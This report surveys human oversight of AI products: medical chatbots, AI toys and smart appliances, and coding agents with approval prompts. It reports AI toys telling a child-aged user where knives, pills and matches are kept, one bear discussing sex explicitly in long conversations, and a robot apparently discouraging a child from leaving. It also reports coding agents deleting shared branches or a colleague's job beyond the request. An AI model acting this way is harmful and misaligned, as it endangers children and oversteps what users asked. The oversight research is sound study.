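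Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and a participant got credit for naming at least one of them.

Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The researchers collected 600 answers from each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

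| | Model alone | People with a model | People without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | over 40% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The figure of over 40 per cent comes from Science News. People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than people without one, and no better at choosing the level of care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

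The drop from 95 per cent to under 35 probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to include a right one. The level of care is a fairer comparison, because participants and models each chose one of five options. There the gap was about 12 points, and the models by themselves were wrong more than four times in ten, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong level of care.

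Other studies have also found that the models do only modestly better than the public. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. LLMs on their own were right in 57.8 to 76.0 per cent of cases and laypeople in 47.3 to 62.4 per cent. Even a perfect conversation with a chatbot could therefore improve people's decisions only to a limited extent.

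### Where the information was lost

Two participants asked GPT-4o about the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment). Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get medical help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that they might have a migraine and should rest in a dark, quiet room. A real patient who followed that advice could die.

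The second user never mentioned how suddenly the headache began, which a doctor would normally ask about. This omission doesn't excuse GPT-4o's answer. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is itself a warning sign of conditions such as meningitis, so GPT-4o had good reason to recommend urgent care.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person given the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which led the model to give narrow answers.

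The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term in the user's message that was not central to the case, in one instance "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, told Science News that "the problem was interaction with people". The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) puts more of the blame on the models' inaccurate and inconsistent information, and the transcripts support both accounts.

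A second loss occurred after the model had answered. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 times in 100, compared with about 95 when they had the whole scenario. But fewer than 35 in 100 of the participants' final answers included one. By this rough count, more cases went wrong after a correct suggestion had appeared on the screen than before. (The count is rough because some participants may have thought of a condition without the model's help.)

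The participants had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34 per cent, so the participants' own judgement added very little. A chatbot that offers several possibilities leaves the user to choose among them, which is the hardest part of the diagnosis and the part the user is least able to do, even though offering several may seem suitably cautious.

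This is disuse as well as over-reliance, since many participants were shown the right answer but did not use it. Two participants seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them remarked that it "seemed pretty confident". Another withheld information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible way to check a source one doesn't trust, but it deprives the model of facts it needs. Some users did oversee the chatbot successfully. In a scenario about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, and the user guided it to a correct conclusion.

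### Why exam scores did not predict this

Researchers usually measure an LLM's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models typically scored above the 60 per cent needed to pass. Yet in several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Across scenarios, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. This lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because some exam scores were based on very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage).

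An exam question contains the facts that someone with medical training chose to include. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between such a case and what a patient actually reports the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one finally accepted in 66 cases. This suggests that a test that supplies the history leaves out much of the task of diagnosis.

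*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that LLMs may be bad at taking histories because their basic training teaches them to continue the text they are given, not to notice what is missing from it. This is plausible as a tendency, but it isn't a fixed limit. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, 98 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses and 61 per cent of GPT-4o's included a request for more clinical context. However, asking the one question that separates a migraine from a brain haemorrhage is much harder than asking whether the user has anything to add.

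The same commentary makes the stronger claim that a licensing score "points the wrong way" as evidence that a model can safely decide where patients should go. The Oxford results do not support this. Scores mostly did not predict how well users did, and higher scores were not associated with worse results among users.

### Why simulated patients did not predict it either

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so some developers and researchers use a second LLM to simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios. They instructed GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, to use simple language and not to make up symptoms, and then had it consult each of the three models. They ran 300 conversations this way.

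The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3 per cent, both well above the human participants. A developer could correct for a constant overestimate, but the simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the level of care, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated and human scores.

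The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. Each combination of model and scenario ran ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the level of care was either right every time or wrong every time. Among 60 real people with the same scenario and model, some will mention the sudden onset and others will not, whereas one LLM playing every patient tells the story the same way. Developers could give it many personalities and instruct it to forget things, but they would still need data from real people to know whether it forgot the same things they do.

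These tests are still useful for rejecting models, because a model that gives dangerous advice when it has all the facts is unlikely to be safe with a user who leaves some out. A good result shows that the model has the knowledge, but it is weak evidence that a product built on the model will help anyone.

### Invented illnesses and replaced models

The Oxford participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. A person in real pain has a stronger reason to keep asking, and can notice new symptoms or feel exactly where it hurts. But fear and pain might make their account more confused, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The scenarios mostly covered common conditions, which people may partly recognise without help, so the results might differ for rarer ones.

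The control group would also be harder to reproduce. AI-written summaries in search engines were in limited use in autumn 2024, but someone who now searches for a symptom may read an AI's answer without opening a chatbot.

All three models now have successors. Better medical knowledge would do little for a user who leaves out the decisive symptom, but newer models could ask better questions. They could also give better advice on the level of care, where the original three had plenty of room for improvement. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on exams but consider it unclear whether users will benefit.

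OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* summarises a study that tested it with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In 52 per cent of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than it should have. The study was a stress test, so this rate may not apply to ordinary questions, and its cases differ from the Oxford ones. It also involved no users. The product made these errors with facts written up by clinicians, and real users could cause further errors by leaving out information.

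*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions by real users of Symptomate, a public website where people could describe their symptoms through a structured questionnaire or in conversation with an LLM. It records what users said they intended to do next, which does not show whether they sought care or whether the advice was right. Users also chose which version to use, so those who chose the conversation may have differed from the others in age or illness.

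Reviews also find little data on how people actually behave. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that studies of self-diagnosis and of following a chatbot's advice relied largely on what people intended to do. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included only four studies, all of older, rule-based systems. None of this work repeats the Oxford comparison with a current model, so it cannot show whether the gap between model and user has narrowed.

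Fixed questions are one possible remedy, because users who are always asked how quickly a headache started don't have to think to mention it. But fixed questions alone don't make a tool accurate. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, the accuracy of symptom-checking apps ranged from 11.5 to 90.0 per cent.

### "Consult a professional"

Developers commonly warn users, in a chatbot's answers or on the screen around them, that the AI is not a doctor, that they should see one, or that AI can make mistakes. Such warnings are the lowest kind of measure in the hierarchy of controls.

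Chatbots may give medical advice without any warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 health questions that people had typed into search engines and symptom checkers. The share of answers stating that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models. Across all years, such statements appeared in only 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of answers about medicines, where a mistake can do a lot of harm.

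Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to consult a physician, so their results do not show that chatbots have stopped sending people to doctors. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 41 models, found that many gave lay users hedged and simplified answers to questions about mental health, while clinicians who described the same case got something more like a colleague's opinion. The decline in disclaimers is not uniform either. GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9 per cent of its responses in the hip X-ray study, but in no more than 11.7 per cent of its responses to mammograms in the study by Sharma and colleagues, which used different prompts and images. A manufacturer that relies on the model to give the warning should therefore check that the warning appears for the questions its own users ask.

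A disclaimer fixed to the screen solves that problem, but there is little evidence that it changes what people do. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants said they would seek a second opinion. The exchanges also differed in accuracy and tone, so the study could not isolate the effect of the disclaimer. It also recorded only what participants said they would do.

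The same survey gives some idea of how well people spot wrong advice without a warning. More than three-quarters of participants rejected wrong advice about heartburn, but only 41.7 per cent did so for chest pain, and the same share for a headache with disturbed vision. The survey tested only one wrong answer per complaint, and no clinician had confirmed which answers were wrong. If the pattern holds, people are worst at catching errors about the most serious symptoms.

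More detailed warnings can lower trust in AI. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults either to see that one-line warning below a chat window or to work through a series of cards explaining the risks of LLMs with examples. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the one-line warning and 2.73 with the cards. The cards did not raise participants' confidence in deciding when to rely on AI, which was 3.97 with the line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

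The cards had advantages over an ordinary disclaimer, because each stayed on the screen for five seconds before participants could respond, and participants had to rate its importance. Few companies would require this of customers before every question. Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and did not test whether people became more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones, so the lower trust they found may not be better calibrated.

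A warning on every answer cannot help with this, because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are dangerously wrong and all 100 advise the user to see a doctor. A user who always obeys makes 100 appointments and gains little from the chatbot, while one who learns to ignore the advice is exposed to all five errors. Warnings that appear only sometimes can be just as uninformative. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between the share of DeepSeek's answers that had a disclaimer and the share that were potentially harmful.

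"Consult a professional" also leaves out how soon to do so. Someone with a brain haemorrhage could follow that advice by booking an appointment for next week. A chatbot can tell them to go to hospital immediately, and explain that the reason is their sudden, severe headache, but only if it has found out how the headache began.

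## AI toys and household products: parents and owners as supervisors

In the home, the person overseeing an AI product is often not the person at risk from it. A parent might set up a talking toy and go to cook dinner while a child talks to it in the next room. If the toy gives a dangerous answer, the parent, who would recognise the danger, isn't there to hear it, and the child may be too young to see anything wrong. By contrast, a driver who stops watching the road risks their own life, and someone who believes a chatbot's bad medical advice is often the one harmed.

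Parents have always supervised toys without any training. This works fairly well with ordinary toys because damage is usually visible. "If a toy breaks, we know it right away," said Teresa Murray of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, in a press release from NYPIRG (2025). She added that parents do not necessarily know when a chatbot has talked to their child in a way the parents would object to.

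Manufacturers could once check what a talking toy would say. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, chose its replies from thousands of prewritten lines, so someone could read every line before the doll went on sale. Newer toys pass the child's words to a large language model, which composes a new reply each time. Nobody can read those replies in advance, so the manufacturer relies on filters and instructions to the model and, where these fail, on the parent. Nearly half of parents have bought or considered buying AI toys or devices for their children, according to a poll released by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology.

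### What the testers heard

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four chatbot toys. One could not stay online long enough to be tested. The others were Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy; Grok, a plush rocket from Curio, unrelated to the AI model of that name; and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen. Curio markets Grok for ages 3 to 12, and Miko markets its robot for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy gave no age range.

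The researchers talked to the toys without any children taking part. They set the user's age to five on the two toys that had such a setting. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, with some questions early in a conversation and others during conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

Grok deflected most questions about dangerous objects, though it suggested looking for plastic bags in a kitchen drawer. Miko 3 gave likely places for plastic bags and matches. Kumma gave locations for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When asked about knives, it advised the child to ask an adult for help only after mentioning a kitchen drawer and a knife block.

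Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match after the researchers switched it from its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to one from the French company Mistral. FoloToy let every owner make the same switch. Assessors can therefore learn little about how the bear behaves with one model by testing it with another.

In short exchanges, all three toys tended to avoid sex, drugs and violence or refer the child to an adult, although Kumma often gave some information first. They differed more in longer conversations. Once a researcher had raised a sexual topic, Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed it explicitly and introduced practices the researcher had not mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows longer. Grok kept to its limits. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, and could not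 name a researcher's favourite colour immediately after he had told it. Its poor memory makes it a duller companion, but also gives conversations little chance to drift.

Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex as their researchers did. They also note that the toys' answers varied, and present the ones they report as a sample. The tests therefore show what the toys could say, but not how often a child would hear it. They do cast doubt on the check a careful parent is most likely to make, which is to chat with the toy for five minutes before handing it over. A parent who did this with Kumma might have noticed that it answered quite freely, but would probably not have seen how it behaved later.

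In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated AI toys an "unacceptable" risk overall after tests of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the assessment advised against these toys for children under 5 and urged "extreme caution" for those aged 6 to 13.

Common Sense Media judged Miko 3 more harshly than the toy's filters alone would suggest because it also considered privacy and emotional attachment. Murray and colleagues had also seen reasons for concern about attachment. When a researcher told Miko 3 that he wanted to play with his friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. In another exchange, it responded to a request to leave by showing a frightened expression and suggesting something else to do. The researchers could not tell whether the company had intended this to keep children playing. A parent listening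 from the next room for bad language would not notice a problem in either exchange.

### What parents could see and control

Parental controls are supposed to make up for the parent's absence. Murray and colleagues found the following on the three toys:

| | Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what the child and toy said | Full transcript | None | None |
| Report on time and activities | None | Yes, but inaccurate | None |
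| Working time limit on the toy | None | None | None |
| Alert when a sensitive topic comes up | None | None | None |
| Way to switch the toy off remotely | None | None | None |

Miko's app reported 19 minutes of use in a week when the researchers had used the robot for over an hour. Miko also advertised screen-time limits to parents who paid for a subscription. The researchers bought one and set a limit of 30 minutes a day with a reminder every 15 minutes, but the robot kept running past the limit and gave no reminders. The limits applied only to the children's section of the phone app. Controls like these can be worse than none, because a parent who has paid for a limit and sees a report of 19 minutes has good reason to stop checking.

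Reports on a child's development may also be unreliable. Common Sense Media found that the "parental insights" in toy apps were frequently inaccurate, and told parents to rely on watching and talking to their children.

Curio's transcripts were the best of these tools. The researchers found them reasonably accurate and easy to read, and the app showed them as the conversation took place. But a busy parent will usually read them afterwards, too late to prevent the first bad answer. The parent can still usefully talk to the child or take the toy away.

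Reading the transcripts also takes time. If a child and a toy together speak 100 words a minute, an hour of play produces 6,000 words, which take about half an hour to read. Few parents will keep this up after twenty harmless transcripts. An automatic alert could point them to the passage that matters, but they would learn to ignore it if too many alerts were false.

Better supervision can also mean less privacy. Curio said it deleted the audio promptly but kept transcripts for 90 days unless parents removed them sooner. Grok listened whenever it was on, and several times it joined the researchers' conversations. Kumma recorded only while someone pressed its paw, which the researchers considered the safest way for a toy to listen, but it also had the weakest filters of the toys.

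### Who acted when the toys failed

Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma and later made changes after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025). By mid-December the bear was back on sale. PIRG retested it and found that it no longer explained kinks or how to light matches (*Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*).

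FoloToy responded quickly, and its changes removed the failures reported in the news. But a company can block the answers that testers have published without fixing a model's tendency to drift in long conversations. Long tests on new topics would show whether FoloToy had done more than block those answers.

The case also shows how responsibility is spread along the supply chain. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, yet it allows toy companies to build products for younger children on its models. It told Murray and colleagues that it requires those companies to keep minors safe, gives them tools to detect harmful content and monitors for violations. The researchers could not establish whether toy companies had to use the tools. The suspension came only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it.

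Getting access to the models appears to be easy. *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) summarises a PIRG report from March 2026, for which researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. Major AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. In PIRG's appeal to supporters, *AI chatbots aren't for kids*, Park (2026) argues that AI companies should not outsource child safety to third parties. The argument is fair because the company that trained the model is better able to make it suitable for children than a small toymaker is, and far better able than a parent.

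Age labels are a weaker remedy. OPB reports that the first products from Mattel's partnership with OpenAI will not be aimed at children under 13, which avoids the hardest cases if Mattel keeps to it. But Common Sense Media found advertisements showing children aged 3 to 8 with toys labelled for ages 13 and over. When a company advertises a toy this way, use by a five-year-old is foreseeable.

Regulators have established tests for physical hazards in toys. In the United States, a part counts as a choking hazard if it fits inside a tube 2.25 inches long and 1.25 inches wide, and the result is the same every time. A chatbot may pass a test question once and fail it the next time, so a comparable test would need many long conversations and an agreed failure rate. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children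 and teenagers. In March 2026 US senators demanded federal action on AI toys, according to the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026).

### The British search for evidence of harm

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), which regulates most consumer products in the UK, has twice commissioned a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, to look for such problems. OPSS's *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021, sometimes dated 2022) combined a literature review with an online workshop and interviews with 48 people, including manufacturers, academics, lawyers and safety testers. The November 2024 update (OPSS, 2024) used only desk research.

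Both studies cover products such as toys, appliances and smart speakers, but exclude vehicles, medicines and food. They therefore leave out Tesla's driver-assistance systems, where the evidence that supervision can fail is strongest. Their conclusions are limited to products used in the home.

The update groups the possible problems under five headings:

- Robustness and predictability. A cleaning robot trained in rooms without open stairs may behave unsafely near a staircase, and inaccurate information may lead someone into danger. OPSS considers this the main route to physical injury, including mechanical, electrical and thermal hazards.
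- Transparency. Owners may not know that a product uses AI, and after an accident even its developers may be unable to explain what went wrong.
- Security. An attacker might take control of an appliance, or a lost connection might disable some of its functions.
- Fairness. A product may work badly for some groups, such as a voice assistant that misunderstands people with speech impairments.
- Privacy. A product may infer sensitive facts about its owner or expose personal data.

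Both studies found little evidence that these hazards had hurt anyone. For the update, the consultants searched the AI Incidents Monitor, the OECD's database of news reports. It held 11,536 incidents and hazards from all industries, of which 167 were under consumer products. Only four of those concerned the UK between December 2017 and June 2024. These included facial recognition in shops and software that bought up popular toys for resale, but none involved the household products in the study.

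This is weak evidence that the products are safe. Kitchen burns rarely make the news, and when they do, the reporter may not know that the oven used AI. The 2021 study lists as one likely reason for the lack of evidence that AI's role in an accident is hard to identify. Its other explanations, that few products used much AI and that manufacturers had already considered safety, may well be right too. OPSS also acknowledges that AI may have prevented some accidents, which would be even less likely to show up in a database.

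The toy tests change part of the finding. The OECD separates an AI incident, in which harm occurs, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. Murray and colleagues documented hazards in toys that anyone could buy, but no child injured by a toy. The risks from AI toys can therefore no longer be called theoretical, as OPSS could call them in 2024, but evidence of actual harm from toys is still limited. The family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT has sued OpenAI for wrongful death, but that case concerns a chatbot, not a toy.

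The update also shows how easily desk research can miss this kind of hazard. It notes that the EU's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. But its account of Curio's plush toys covers their transcripts and the company's promises about data, not whether the toys might say anything dangerous. The consultants could have checked by buying a few toys and talking to them for an hour, which is roughly what PIRG did a year later.

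### An oven in an empty house

In one of the OPSS's hypothetical examples, an attacker switches on an oven while the owner is out and nobody is home to supervise it. Suppose the owner can control the oven by phone, and the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the owner will be notified if the oven comes on unexpectedly and will switch it off.

An oven can overheat at any hour, but the owner is on the loop only while awake, reachable and connected. Nobody acts on the notification if the owner is on a plane or asleep with the phone on silent. If the home's internet connection has failed, the oven may be unable to send the notification or receive the command to switch off. An attacker could also suppress the notification, and the OPSS example assumes that the owner gets no warning.

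Having more time to respond does not help if nobody is watching. Researchers at University College London and Cambridge devised a scenario in which a smart pet feeder fails while its owner is far from home, and the pet goes hungry for a week. A Tesla driver may have only seconds to respond, while the pet's owner has days but doesn't know that anything is wrong.

The manufacturer can protect the house without the owner's help by fitting a cut-out that limits the oven's temperature and a timer that turns the oven off after a few hours. Both should work without the internet and independently of the AI, so that one fault or attack cannot disable everything. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and shutting down an oven at worst spoils a meal.

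The manufacturer could also require someone to press a button on the oven before it will accept remote commands. The owner could press it after checking that the oven is empty or holds only food, and still start dinner from the office. The owner would then make the check while awake and standing in front of the oven. That check won't help if a tea towel falls onto the hob an hour later, so the oven still needs the cut-out.

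### When owners blame themselves

An owner who comes home to a smoky kitchen has to decide whether the oven failed or they used it badly. That judgment affects whether they complain, and so whether anyone else learns of the fault. Bechlivanidis, Zhu and Osman (2021), in *Public Perceptions of Smart Products*, studied such judgments for OPSS in three online experiments with 1,850 UK residents. Each participant read about one imaginary smart product that did a job its user would normally do, such as a ladder that senses when it is safe to climb. They rated the product, read about a failure, and then said whom they would blame and what they would do.

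The first experiment used a ladder, an oven, a pet feeder, a nappy, a mug and a heated jacket. Participants blamed the manufacturer most, with an average rating of 75 per cent, followed by the regulator (54), themselves (50) and the retailer (41). They rated each party separately, so the figures do not add up to 100. They rated themselves far more likely to keep using the product, but more carefully (87 per cent), than to complain to a consumer body (44) or a regulator (33).

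The researchers also varied the product's price and how careful the user had been. Price did not affect blame. Participants whose scenario described a careful user blamed themselves less and everyone else more. This could be a problem for products meant to save effort. An owner who relaxes because the oven is supposed to monitor the food has taken less care, and may feel guilty when the oven fails to monitor it.

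Participants who thought the smart version was safer than the ordinary one blamed themselves more and the other parties less. They were also less inclined to return the product or complain. Bechlivanidis and colleagues explain that people who believe a product is safe infer that they must have caused any accident by mishandling it.

The second experiment tested whether a manufacturer could produce this effect through advertising. Some participants read about an iron, oven or highchair whose smart features made it safer, and others read about a version whose features made it more convenient. Ratings of blame for third parties were almost the same, at 59.1 and 58.2 per cent. This is no detectable difference, so it doesn't support the report's conclusion that advertising a product's safety reverses the earlier pattern. The descriptions also failed to persuade many participants, as 24 per cent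 still thought the "safe" version was riskier than an ordinary product.

In the third experiment, participants judged for themselves whether each of nine products was meant to provide safety or convenience. Those who saw safety as the purpose again blamed third parties less. This supports a link between perceived safety and blame but does not show that one causes the other, because people who generally trust technology may both consider smart products safe and forgive their makers. The effect on complaints is even less certain, because the report states that participants who saw a product as safety-oriented were more likely to take aggressive action, the opposite of what the first experiment found.

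All of the failures were imaginary, and someone with a real burn might complain more readily. If the pattern holds in real homes, regulators will hear least about the products that owners trust most. The OECD's database draws on news reports rather than complaints, so the small number of incidents in it is not direct evidence of this. But a regulator that investigates only after complaints should expect to miss some faults, which is a practical concern for the UK's proposed product safety framework.

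Bechlivanidis and colleagues recommend that manufacturers state clearly what the owner remains responsible for and when a product can be left unsupervised. Owners could then judge more accurately whether a failure was their fault, if they read the instructions. Connected products can also provide evidence that does not depend on whom the owner blames. For example, an oven that shuts down because it has overheated can record the event and alert the manufacturer, even if the owner does not report it.

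## Coding agents: users who approve each action

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, but they can ask the user for a decision every few minutes. The user asks for a task, such as fixing a bug in a login page. A language model then reads the relevant files and issues commands, using each result to choose the next, until it finishes or gets stuck. Those commands can delete files, change a live database or send data to an outside server, so a mistake can do harm before anyone looks at the finished code.

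Many coding agents show an approval prompt before they act. The user is then in the loop in the strictest sense, because the agent does nothing until they approve. These users also work under better conditions than most people who oversee AI products, because they are often professional programmers who are already at the screen and can refuse an action without putting anyone in danger.

### What the user has to judge

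Anthropic has published data on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings originally required approval for every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The user reads the command and approves it, rejects it, or tells the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

To judge a command well, the user needs to know what it does, what it will affect, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it falls within the original request. The command's wording often shows only the first of these. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user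 may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked it to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both commands would have looked like what the user had asked for, and the user would have had to check where the branches were or who owned the job to spot the error.

Telling the agent not to ask again can remove much more protection than it seems to. Always allowing a code formatter, which tidies a program's layout, is fairly harmless, but always allowing Python permits practically anything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files and then run it. The user approves a whole category of commands at once and sees no prompt when a dangerous one comes up later.

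### What the usage data show

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93 per cent. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic published the newer one to justify replacing most prompts with automated screening, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

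Many users have also switched off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that always allowed some shell commands. Depending on how one reads Anthropic's percentages, between about a quarter and a half of all users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely.

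People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also self-reported, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

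Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that these users do not intervene much more often. The data fit either reading. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, though some corrections may have prevented it. The experienced users were also unusually active, and may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

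### One harmful command in two thousand

An approval rate of 97 per cent is, by itself, little evidence that a user is careless. Suppose a user gets 200 prompts a day and one command in 2,000 is harmful, so the user meets a harmful command once every ten working days. An overseer who rejected only harmful commands would approve 99.95 per cent of them all. A user who approves 97 per cent rejects 60 commands in those ten days, at least 59 of them for some other reason, such as preferring a different approach. The approval rate is therefore almost no guide to whether the user would reject the harmful one.

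Attention fades at this rate because someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 1,999 times out of 2,000. Each prompt also delays work that the user wants done, and looks much like the one before. If a harmful command gets through, the damage may surface days later, when nobody connects it with a particular click. The user therefore gets hardly any practice at refusing. Programmers can probably click "approve" without taking in the command, just as Bainbridge's plant operators could write down readings without noticing the numbers.

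Users look harder at some requests than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic. They reject plans more often than individual actions partly because of taste, since people often have views about how to build something but rarely about a command that lists files. Still, the difference suggests that the same people will exercise judgement when a request is substantial.

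### The planted command

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who approves it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The automated screening blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

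At the testers' rate, the user with 200 prompts a day would spend about 41 hours approving commands for each harmful one they stopped.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so breaks alone would not prevent most of these approvals.

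The testers were working in an artificial environment where nothing of theirs was at risk. A programmer who knows the name of the company's live database would be more likely to notice it in a command, and would have more reason to care. People do sometimes catch dangerous actions in their own work. Anthropic's test set of 52 such actions from real sessions included some that employees had refused. The catch rate on real projects may well be higher than 13.6 per cent, but it would have to be much higher to be good.

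Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatically screened ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises manual review for changes to important live systems, so the manual sessions may have contained more work that could go badly wrong.

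### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers, so the study is independent of Anthropic but not of the AI industry. The findings are based on the developers' own accounts, which may differ from what they actually did.

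Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some listed things the agent must never delete, or maintained a file of standing instructions. They drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small pieces, partly to have less to check afterwards. Others kept the default settings. Hardly anyone watched the agent while it worked. The signs of trouble were usually indirect, such as a task taking unusually long. One developer found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it midway.

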